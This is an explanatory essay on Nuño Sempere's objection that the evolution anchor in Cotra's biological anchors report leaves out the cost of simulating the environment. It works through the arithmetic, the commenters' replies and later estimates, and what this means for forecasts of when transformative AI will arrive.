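# Nuño Sempere's skepticism about the evolution anchor in the biological anchors report

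## What the evolution anchor is and how it reaches 10^41 operations

The evolution anchor is an estimate that training an advanced AI system would take about 10^41 FLOP if it required as much computation as natural selection did to produce the human brain. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these performed per second. The estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, which is a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. It is the highest of the report's six estimates, each of which starts from a biological quantity.

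Nuño Sempere is a forecaster who co-founded the forecasting group Samotsvety and later became head of another, Sentinel. He objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (August 2022) that the 10^41 figure includes only the computation inside animals' brains and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world around them. How much this matters depends on how the figure was derived and what people use it for.

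### How the report arrives at a date

The "TAI" in the title stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra gave a measurable version, in which growth becomes ten times faster and the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

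That is too hard to forecast directly, so she instead forecasts the year in which somebody could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once copies of it were at work everywhere. The computation needed for training falls as researchers find better algorithms, while the computation that a well-funded project can buy rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is when such a project can first buy as much computation as the training needs. Because the requirement is a probability distribution over many possible amounts, the forecast is a distribution over dates.

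Scott Alexander gives the numbers behind the rising curve in *Biological Anchors*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of GDP.

The requirement is harder to estimate, and Cotra uses biology to do it. A human brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one FLOP, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Earlier forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil mostly took that figure and asked when a computer that powerful would be cheap. As Cotra told Filan, that leaves out the computation needed to find the program that makes such a computer intelligent. Her six anchors are guesses at how much computation that search would take.

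Three of them assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, running at 10^16 FLOP/s, and extrapolate from how much training existing networks need. They differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The typical horizon is about half a minute in the short version, nine hours in the medium one and a year in the long one. Training compute is the model's FLOP/s, times the seconds in one horizon, times the number of horizons it must be trained on, so it increases in proportion to the length of the horizon.

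The lifetime anchor starts from what one brain does between birth and the age of 32, about 10^24 FLOP, and adjusts upwards, since AI systems learn far less efficiently than children. The genome anchor supposes that the model has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra gave them these weights:

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
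| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these: more than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

Astral Codex Ten summarizes the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These dates now look considerably too late. Other accounts of the same model round differently. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055, while Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) puts her original results at roughly 15% by 2036 with a median around 2050. When Cotra released the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were still very much in flux and did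 not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### Multiplying out the history of animal brains

The premise of the evolution anchor is that human engineers are only about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra imagines them starting from something as primitive as a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons, and supposes that clever design saves very little computation compared with simulating natural selection from there. Training would then take as much computation as evolution did, counting all the computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. She estimates this total by multiplying a length of time by a rate of computation.

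For the time, she reasons that since virtually all animals have neurons, the first ones probably appeared around when animals split off from the rest of complex-celled life. The database timetree.org puts that split about 600 million years ago. A year has a little over 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the period is just under 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she writes as 10^16. (A few lines later she rounds it to a billion years. Factors of two or three hardly matter here.)

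For the rate she counts worms. Nematodes are tiny and extremely numerous, with between 10^20 and 10^22 alive at any moment, and she takes 10^21. Each gets 10^4 FLOP/s. The species that biologists know best, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so this is close to what the rule of thumb for the human brain would give. The sum is then short:

- 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each = 10^25 FLOP/s
- 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

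The evolution anchor uses nematodes to estimate the computation involved in evolving human intelligence. The justification is a comparison with humans. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the total for nematodes. One human brain performs as many operations per second as 10^11 nematodes, but there are about 1.4 × 10^11 nematodes for every human. The human population also reached seven billion only recently. For nearly all of the 600 million years there were no humans, whereas animals with tiny nervous systems have probably been about as common as they are now. The estimate therefore treats the average creature as something like a nematode and ignores insects, fish and everything else in between. Sempere doesn't dispute this part. He had not checked the literature, but he found it plausible that small and large brains contribute about equally.

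Alexander's first article uses different factors, with 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s, but reaches the same 10^41 as the report. His later retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives the anchor as 10^45, which appears to be a slip.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP in one of the most expensive training runs of 2019. At 10^25 FLOP/s, evolution would use that much in a hundredth of a second.

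Cotra treats 10^41 as the middle of a wide distribution. She built the distribution by putting a spread on each factor, then adding a further spread with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and a longer tail on the low side. She also says she spent the least time on this hypothesis.

She considered lowering her central estimate. Animal populations are as large as their habitats can support, which is probably far more animals than the search for intelligence required, and survival is a noisy test of ability. An engineer could run a smaller population through cleaner tests. She left the figure alone partly because it might be too low for other reasons. It omits the evolution of whatever came before true neurons, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nerves. She called letting the two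 kinds of error offset each other "an easy fudge". She does not list the animals' surroundings among the possible omissions.

She also had a more formal reason. Shifting the anchor down by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon neural network at 10^38, which makes little sense for a hypothesis meant to represent less efficient training.

### What 10^41 operations would cost

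At 2020 prices, 10^41 FLOP would have cost 10^24 dollars, around ten billion times the annual output of the world economy. The anchor can produce a date in this century only because the requirement falls over time. According to the fourth and last part of the report, better algorithms halve the requirement about every two years, up to a total saving of five orders of magnitude, which takes it from 10^41 in 2020 to about 10^36 by 2100. No other anchor gets as large a saving. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors get two orders of magnitude each, presumably because a method that already needs little compute has less waste to remove.

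Even so, the evolution anchor alone gives late dates. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, it reaches a 50% chance only in about 2090 and then stays near 50%. By that account, savings from algorithms and cheaper hardware both run out within about 50 years, and after that only economic growth adds anything.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years for 50 years, it halves 20 times and falls by a factor of about a million, so a dollar eventually buys 10^23 FLOP. A typical evolution-sized run of 10^36 FLOP would then cost $10 trillion. An economy the size of the United States in 2020, growing at 3% a year, would be worth a little over $220 trillion by 2100. One percent of that is about $2 trillion, so the run would still be too expensive by a factor of four or five. That gap is small relative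 to the width of the distribution, so the odds that an evolution-sized run will be affordable by 2100 are about even.

### A forecast or an upper bound

The 10% in the table is the probability, in Cotra's forecast, that the minimum computation needed lies in the range the evolution anchor describes and not lower. On this reading, the anchor is a minor component of the report. It mostly makes late dates more probable, and removing it would leave most of the forecast intact.

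The number is also used as an upper bound, an amount of computation that would very probably be enough. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. If engineers could use as much computation as evolution did, they ought to have a good chance of producing it too, and they should need less because they can aim at what they want. Cotra puts about 90% on the claim that this amount or less would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020. That figure is the sum of the weights on all six anchors, including the 10% on the evolution anchor, because if any of the anchors with lower estimates is right, the amount of computation evolution used is more than enough.

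One reason she gave for the 90% was that machine learning had already made substantial progress on things animals evolved to do well, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with a minute fraction of the computation evolution used. She also cited the computation saved by smaller populations and cleaner tests. Finally, a training run of 10^41 FLOP is almost 20 orders of magnitude beyond anything affordable in 2020, so far outside experience that she doubted even experts could say with confidence that it would fail. She thought a 25% chance that the anchor is too low would be defensible, but could not see how someone would defend 50% or more. If it is too low, the report assumes no transformative AI for the rest of the century.

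Karnofsky uses the anchor in this second way, as a bound. He calls the evolution analysis very conservative because machine learning can make much faster progress than the trial and error of natural selection. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the whole framework as a way to bound the date. Sempere reads the anchor as a bound too. He notes that it carries only 10% of the weight, but says it still matters to him because he accepts that rerunning evolution, or spending as much computation as evolution did, would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. He values it as an outside view, a forecast from a comparable past case that does not depend on a detailed model of how AI training works.

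The effect of an error in the sum depends on whether the anchor is used as a forecast or as an upper bound. A miscount by a factor of 100 matters little to a forecast that already allows for several orders of magnitude either way, particularly if the anchor has a weight of only 10%. An upper bound still holds if the count is too high, but it is no longer justified if the count is too low. If evolution really took 10^50 operations to produce human intelligence, its success is no evidence that 10^41 would suffice, and anyone who still believed in 10^41 would have to rely on arguments like Cotra's about how much better engineers can do than natural selection.

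## Sempere's objection that the simulated world is missing from the sum

Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution would probably work, but objects that 10^41 FLOP may be far too little to do it.

Neurons respond to stimuli. To work out what a worm's neurons do, a simulation has to work out what the worm touches and smells, and for that it needs some model of the soil around the worm. Real worms get their soil free, but in a computer it costs operations for every second of simulated time. The full cost is therefore

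time × (neurons + environment)

and Cotra's sum contains only time × neurons.

Sempere's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Training it meant keeping track of the stones on the board as well as running the neural network. The example shows that simulating the environment adds computation, but it gives little indication of how much, because updating a Go board takes almost no computation compared with running the network. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, thought that counting only the neurons probably saves orders of magnitude of computation. But nobody knows in advance how to make those neurons fire correctly without also computing the environment.

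Sempere did not estimate how much computation simulating the environment would take. He left it to others to find the least detailed world in which natural selection might still produce intelligent life, and to work out how much computation simulating that world would take. He expected the objection to shift most readers' views slightly, by between 0.1% and 10%, and by more if they relied mainly on the evolution anchor, as he did.

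Misha Yagudin, the other reviewer, pointed out that Cotra may not mean a simulation of evolution. She may be counting operations in brains only to measure how much searching natural selection did. If so, her sum doesn't need to include a simulated world. But it also doesn't describe a rerun of evolution, so the claim that 10^41 would be enough needs some other support.

### How large the missing cost would have to be

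Let N be the cost of all the neurons, 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, and E the cost of the environment over the same second. Adding the environment multiplies the anchor by 1 + E/N. Yagudin suggested how worried to be at different values of E/N:

| E/N | New total (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude added | Yagudin's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10^41 | 0.04 | within the model's precision |
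| 1 | 2 × 10^41 | 0.3 | "concerning" |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^42 | 1 | "a mistake" |
| 10^10 | 10^51 | 10 | "a disaster" |

The middle two verdicts seem too harsh. Cotra's rounding of evolutionary time already leaves out almost a factor of two, and her distribution is far wider than that. Simulating the environment would have to take thousands of times as much computation as simulating the neurons before omitting it mattered much, at least at 2020 levels of efficiency.

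Sempere's own examples fall far below that. He put the video game Minecraft at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s by adding the speeds of the recommended processor and graphics card. Simulating the neurons takes twenty trillion times as much computation, and he acknowledged in a footnote that the Minecraft figure was tiny by comparison. For a planet-sized world, he pointed to a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that performs 60 petaFLOPS, or 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It would take about 170 million of those to match the neurons.

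Even this overstates the compute needed to simulate weather, since weather computers simulate the weather faster than it happens. Ahuja and Schmidt (2024), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a simulation of the global atmosphere that took about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day. That is roughly 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, about the same as Minecraft. They calculate that running either the Minecraft hardware or the atmosphere hardware for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which leaves the anchor at 10^41.

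A weather model doesn't simulate the food a worm would eat. For the objection to succeed, the simulation would need a world much more detailed than such models provide, or a separate world for each animal. Giving each of 10^21 nematodes a computer able to run Minecraft would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s and raise the anchor to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

The most extreme option is to simulate the world atom by atom. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* assumes one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the surroundings, which gives 10^60 FLOP. The post gives the figure as 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typo. They consider one FLOP per atom much too low, because atoms interact and the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary.

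Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the issue ten years before Sempere, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012). They estimated the computation needed to simulate evolution's neurons and noted that they had left out bodies and surroundings, whereas evolution had a physically realistic world "for free". They agreed that simulating the world with perfect physical accuracy would take a hopelessly large amount of computation. But they doubted that the environment most like nature is the best one for evolving intelligence, and thought an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better.

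### Cotra's reason for leaving it out

Cotra does discuss environments, though separately from her derivation of the anchor. She says all her anchors assume that running the model accounts for the overwhelming majority of training compute. This is clearly true for a model that works only with text, code, images, audio and video. She also thinks that abstract worlds that take little compute to simulate, such as mathematical ones, could be rich enough to train a transformative model, although she is "not confident".

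Even if training required a rich simulated world, she expects the model to need more computation than the world. As she understood it, running an agent that plays a video game took roughly as much computation as running the game. Those agents were far from perfect, so larger ones could keep improving in the same game, and the agent's share of the computation would rise. Where a world needs several intelligent agents, they can all be copies of one model. She therefore added no term for the environment.

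This argument is reasonable for large neural networks, but it applies poorly to the evolution anchor, where the typical creature is a worm running at 10^4 FLOP/s. Minecraft takes 50 million times as much computation, so 50 million worms would have to share one copy of the game before simulating them took as much computation as simulating their world.

When a reader pointed Sempere to the passage, he answered that it discusses his concern but doesn't clearly defeat it. He did not blame Cotra, whose report was already long, but he was dissatisfied with people using the anchor as an actual upper bound when this part of it rested on "likely". Another reader thought Cotra's assumption suited this anchor less well than her others, in which training is much like today's. Somebody replied that the evolution anchor needs more computation because it needs far more experience, which could come from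 playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. The environment's share of the computation would then not have to be any larger. Neither of them had evidence to settle the disagreement.

### A graphics card for every ten metres

The most detailed reply to Sempere was a calculation in the comments on his post. If simulating the neurons takes 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so this allows roughly 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. A square ten metres on a side would get about 10^12 FLOP/s, which the commenter took to be about what a high-end graphics card could do. That seemed enough for a very detailed physical simulation. A smaller planet with more habitable land would need less computation, as would a program that simulates only the areas where there are creatures.

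The worms are again the difficulty, because each square would contain 200 million of them on average, leaving about 4,000 FLOP/s for the surroundings of each one. The commenter recognised this, and estimated that a proper graphics card for every nematode, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would add about seven orders of magnitude. But the commenter did not think the worms mattered much, and preferred to give a card to each of some ten billion human-sized creatures, which could then have about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for near-photorealistic graphics.

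The compute budget is so large only because Cotra counted the worms' neurons, yet the commenter uses it to simulate a world in which worms hardly matter. The calculation may still show that 10^41 FLOP is enough for some simulation that would produce intelligence, but not that it is enough to simulate the history that we know produced it.

Sempere also noted that animals and objects move between squares, so neighbouring squares have to keep exchanging information unless the world is a series of separate rooms. He agreed that a program could save effort on empty regions, but worried about keeping the world consistent and about the memory this would take. He decided that his main worry was running time. To simulate 600 million years in ten years, the program would have to run 60 million times faster than real time, and there is a limit to how much of that speed can come from running more computers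 in parallel.

The commenter answered that running time is irrelevant, because the bound is a thought experiment about whether a computation of that size would work if somebody did it. Sempere replied that the amount of computation then no longer predicts a date by itself, since people must also be able to use it in this way. The commenter granted that delays in passing signals could lengthen the run by decades, but thought this hardly mattered for anyone's forecast. Sempere agreed that they were "in the weeds". He had found the anchor forceful because it could persuade people who were otherwise very sceptical, and he now found it less so.

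### Replacing nature with something cheaper

Other readers thought nobody would need to simulate nature. One was "entirely unconvinced" that the objection mattered. If training data can stand in for a complex environment, developers get most of that environment without having to compute it, and they can simulate whatever else they need with far less computation than nature used. Sempere did not dispute either claim but said the question was one of degree. A world full of agents that affect one another is harder to split across many computers, and he had found it very hard to quantify the simplest world that would suffice.

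There was also some disagreement about whether recorded data can replace a simulated world. A recording does not react to an agent's actions, so the recordings would need to include a response to every action the agent might try. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human experts and then improved by playing against itself, and its successor skipped the imitation. Defenders of Cotra's figure replied that self-play makes an environment more complex with little extra computation.

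A related reply is that evolution was wasteful, so savings elsewhere could offset the computation needed to simulate the environment. Cotra mentions oversized populations and noisy tests, and Shulman and Bostrom add other reasons. Brains use energy and take time to mature, so natural selection often works against intelligence. Where animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. A great deal of selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Engineers could avoid much of this. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows.

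Sempere responded that Cotra had "estimated something else" rather than estimating the computation evolution used and then adjusting it for human ingenuity. This is a fair criticism of her method, but it doesn't settle whether the bound holds. If the environment adds seven orders of magnitude and better design removes ten, 10^41 is still more than enough, though both numbers are guesses. The anchor was attractive to a sceptic because evolution had actually happened. Someone who defends it by assuming a better-designed world that takes less computation to simulate is relying on a judgement about engineering instead.

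### An environment that stays expensive

One commenter argued that even a modest amount of compute for simulating the environment matters. In Cotra's model, better algorithms eventually reduce the evolution anchor's requirement from 10^41 FLOP to about 10^36. But she based her rates of improvement on trends in machine learning, and there is little reason to expect physics simulations to improve at the same rate.

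At the 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s from the graphics-card calculation, simulating the environment for 10^16 seconds would take 4 × 10^40 FLOP, which adds less than half to the 2020 total. If simulation methods never improved, the environment would still take 4 × 10^40 FLOP when the computation for the neurons had fallen to 10^36. That is 40,000 times as much, and it would make the total requirement nearly five orders of magnitude higher than Cotra's. This is an extreme case, as simulation methods will surely improve somewhat, but it shows that an environment that is a minor part of the total in 2020 could later make up most of it.

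The person who made the graphics-card calculation thought simulation might improve more slowly or faster, and noted that Cotra's spreadsheet lets users set the rate separately for each anchor. The critic replied that letting users change an input does not make its published value right. Neither gave the evolution anchor much weight in their own forecasts.

### Luck, and cells without neurons

Apart from the missing simulated world, the anchor may be too low because evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Suppose that a history like Earth's produces human-level intelligence with probability p. Rerunning it until it succeeded would take about 1/p attempts on average, or 10^41/p FLOP. Humans cannot learn p just from the fact that they exist, because of an observer selection effect. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life produced intelligence, every civilisation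 that evolved would find that its own planet had done so.

The conclusion depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. One rule, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. It makes extreme luck very improbable, because a universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains far more beings like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind. The mere fact that humans evolved then gives no information about how hard it was, so other evidence is needed.

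Some of that evidence is encouraging. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet both lineages evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved these abilities separately. These cases cover nearly the whole period that the anchor counts, but not the final step from clever animals to humans. The common ancestor may also already have had some rare and crucial feature.

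Timing also helps to estimate how many very improbable steps evolution had to pass. If each step would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable, then on the rare planets where evolution passes them all, the steps tend to be spread out fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last one and the end of habitability. The Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests fewer than eight such steps in its history, and at most one since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution moderately at most.

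Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil tried to quantify this. He started from a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which, in the median case, one expanding civilisation arises for every 10^20 planets. Erdil adjusted the anchor by at most six orders of magnitude, rather than twenty, because running many separate histories and keeping the best is much less useful than running one history for longer. This gave an anchor between 10^41 and 10^47. He thought no adjustment was necessary if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last ten million years.

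Another of Sempere's readers objected to dividing the world into neurons and environment. Simple organisms solve quite hard problems by processing a lot of information in cells that are not neurons. Sempere's division puts all of this in the environment, which might then have to include working immune systems as well as physics. Shulman and Bostrom cite a figure of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes, which are simple single-celled organisms. Allowing each one FLOP per second would take about 500,000 times as much computation as all the neurons. But a simulation could probably treat most of them in bulk, and engineers can skip much of what cells do. For instance, they have electricity, so they don't need to evolve a metabolism.

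### The attempt to estimate the environment

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt worked on Sempere's research questions during a mentorship programme in 2023, for about ten hours a week over two months. They intended to extend his objection but made little progress. They spent about five hours on how much computation present-day simulations need, and could not tell how that amount would grow in a world with vastly more interactions.

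Ahuja and Schmidt spent another fifteen hours on the simplest world that might produce intelligence. They considered including only the detail that human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microbes that shaped human evolution. They considered a smaller planet, but it would have fewer habitats and fewer organisms, and so fewer mutations. They also considered skipping the long periods in which little happened, but they did not know which periods those were. They concluded that any such shortcut defeats the purpose of the anchor, because the estimate would then describe people's guesses about what would have been enough for evolution instead of what evolution had.

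They turned instead to an approach by Erdil that treats the whole Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the Sun. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, so this supply limits the number of possible operations. Erdil then made large deductions for inefficiency and for energy that played no part in evolution, and arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

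Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human body or a human brain, reasoning that either does more computation per unit of energy than the Earth does on average. This gave them upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

These results are hard to reproduce from the method they describe. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over a million times their figure for the brain. They may have made further deductions like Erdil's, but it would be unwise to take 2 × 10^40 as a tighter bound without knowing what those deductions are.

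A correct figure would not resolve Sempere's objection either. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy supply might not be enough to run a simulation of the Earth.

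## Whether a forecast this wide says more than a prior

Sempere's objection leaves the top of Cotra's already wide range uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP and the evolution anchor sits at 10^41, 17 orders of magnitude higher. If the training requirement could lie anywhere in between, a sceptic can argue, the forecast dates mostly reflect how Cotra chose to spread the probability. The forecast would then add nothing to her prior, the probabilities she held before doing any of the biology.

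In his 2022 post, Sempere says only that leaving out the environment makes the anchor a "less forceful outside view". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came much closer to saying that the forecast adds nothing to a prior in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He noted that the report's median was 30 years away, the same gap that a half-joking law credited to Charles Platt predicts for every AI forecast. He wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced the match.

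Yudkowsky was blunter in a later exchange with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who recalled replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, its users should admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Cotra's model allows that kind of fitting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls such models fragile because modest changes to the inputs can shift the date by decades.

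### Keeping only the two ends of the range

A rough test of the claim uses only the ends of the report's range. Suppose somebody is 85% sure that the requirement lies between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP and spreads that probability evenly, so each of the 17 orders of magnitude gets 5%. The other 15% goes above the top. If simulating the environment moves the top to 10^47, the same 85% covers 23 orders of magnitude and each gets 3.7%. The probability that the requirement is below 10^30 then falls from 30% to 22%.

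Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending turn this into dates. To account for better algorithms, the table uses her figures for the medium-horizon anchor, where the compute requirement halves every two years until it has fallen by a factor of 1,000. Effective compute here means the compute in the largest affordable training run, multiplied by the factor by which the requirement has fallen.

| Year | Effective compute (FLOP) | Cotra's forecast | Even spread up to 10^41 | Even spread up to 10^47 |
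| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | 8 × 10^29 | 10% | 29% | 22% |
| 2052 | 4 × 10^35 | 50% | 58% | 43% |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^38 | almost 80% | 72% | 53% |

For the two later dates, an even spread up to 10^41 gives probabilities within about eight percentage points of the report's, which supports the sceptic. But the even spread takes both of its ends from the report, and raising the upper one lowers the 2100 probability by 19 points, so that bound matters to anyone who reasons this way. The anchors also give a 2031 probability only about a third as high as the even spread does, so Cotra's judgement that the requirement is probably not near the bottom of the range is a substantive claim that could be wrong.

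Later models have also used this range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its central requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra and varies it from 10^33 to 10^41.

### How far Sempere thought readers should move

The bound matters much less inside Cotra's own forecast. The probability she gives for any date is a weighted average, in which the evolution anchor supplies

0.1 × (probability of transformative AI by that date if the evolution anchor is right)

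The bracket is always between 0 and 1, so no correction to the anchor can move the total by more than ten percentage points. The actual effect is smaller, because the anchor alone gives roughly even odds by 2100 and so contributes about five points to the "almost 80%" for that year. If the anchor became completely unaffordable, the total would drop to about 75%.

Sempere's recommended updates are within this limit. He suggested an update of about 0.1% for someone who carefully tracks their timelines in a spreadsheet and doesn't much care about the evolution anchor, and about 10% for someone who had greatly preferred Cotra's forecast to its rivals and now moves all the weight she gave the anchor to much later dates. He thought the second reader should widen their timelines towards later dates and put slightly less trust in Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series, which relies on AI arriving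 this century. They should also think slightly better of the Patient Philanthropy Project, which more or less assumes that advanced AI is not coming soon. One reader disputed the last point, because somebody who expects more time may still think that spending money now does more good than spending it later.

Sempere also mentioned a "meta update" based on whether people find arguments for short timelines more often than arguments for long ones, and on how closely anyone had scrutinised Open Philanthropy's reports. He had not worked out how large this update should be.

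The ceiling of ten points holds only if the other weights stay the same. Cotra has separate arguments for her lower anchors, so she can drop the evolution anchor and keep the rest. But a reader who distrusts all the machine-learning extrapolations, and expects AI this century only because evolution produced intelligence with 10^41 operations, would have no reason left to expect it without that anchor.

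### Who was relying on the bound

One of Sempere's critics on the forum, the commenter who budgeted a graphics card for every ten metres, thought the objection mattered "approximately zero", because a method that needs less compute would work before anyone got near the evolution anchor. Another participant complained that this changed the subject. Sempere had asked whether the bound was too low, and the commenter had defended it, but when the defence ran into trouble, the commenter said the bound didn't matter.

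The commenter then conceded part of the point. They had assumed that everybody used the anchor as a loose upper bound, and had not realised that some people put a lot of probability on it and extrapolated hardware prices for decades until they reached it. A few extra orders of magnitude could add decades or even centuries to those people's forecasts of when AI will arrive. The commenter thought they should stop using the anchor that way. This mostly settles the dispute, because Sempere's correction is important for an argument that his critics did not endorse either.

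Karnofsky's argument falls between the two. In Cold Takes he agrees that nobody will build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error that the report describes, and that the report leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He uses it to decide which probabilities he would find hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | His estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
| --- | --- | --- |
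| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 to 90% |

He gets from the model to these numbers largely by intuition. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into 60 to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% here because he thinks the burden of proof lies with people who predict something so dramatic. For 2100, he relies partly on the claim that it will be affordable by then to match the computation of every animal in history, and partly on there being 80 years to find better methods. Sempere's objection weakens only the first of these reasons.

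These ranges are wide, but they still exclude the view that AI this century is a remote possibility. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky said the report was mainly for people who start from the conventional assumption that such AI is far off. That seems the right audience. Readers with no model of their own can learn a good deal from the report, but those with a better model can learn very little, and someone who already expects AI soon for other reasons would find no argument in it for changing their mind.

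Karnofsky also pointed out that his own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had read the same analysis and arrived at 15 years or less. He offered this as evidence that the report does not force its readers to a particular date. One would also expect this disagreement if readers' forecasts mostly reflected what they believed before reading the report.

### Whether evolution's bill is relevant to engineers

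Yudkowsky mainly objects that the anchors are unrelated to how people will build AI. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw that much power. He sees no point in comparing the amount of computation used by natural selection with the amount used by researchers inventing a new program, because they use it so differently. He also rejected the weaker claim that the calculation gives a soft upper bound, because this assumes that the scaled-up method would work at all. He expected a much larger version of the GPT design of the time to level off not much beyond GPT-3.

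Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if it had reached insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. He thinks AI progress has roughly followed this pattern with computation. He also considers the amount of computation evolution used relevant as an upper limit, though far too high to be a best guess.

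Readers of that reply argued about what people can learn from a very high ceiling. One defender imagined that all countries ban training runs more than ten times larger than today's biggest, and that someone then proves a run a hundred times larger would be enough for human-level AI. Nobody would run one that large, but the defender argued that people should still expect AI sooner than they did before the proof, because if a hundred times is enough, ten times may be enough too after some years of research.

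A critic answered that tenfold reductions in compute are common in software, but reductions of ten or twenty orders of magnitude come only from switching to a fundamentally different kind of algorithm. After such a switch, the compute the old algorithm needed is little evidence of how much the new one needs. Neural networks might stop improving at some size, and the compute needed to simulate natural selection doesn't help predict that size. Another defender replied that learning of a very slow way to solve a problem is often good evidence that a faster one exists. If 20 orders of magnitude separate today's training runs from the ceiling, each should get about 5% of the probability, and if 40 do, each should get about 2.5%.

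The defenders are right that a method known to work sets an upper limit on the compute required, even if people end up using a different method. But that limit doesn't justify spreading the probability evenly below it. An even spread is one way to represent ignorance, and the critic's point about neural networks is a reason to choose another.

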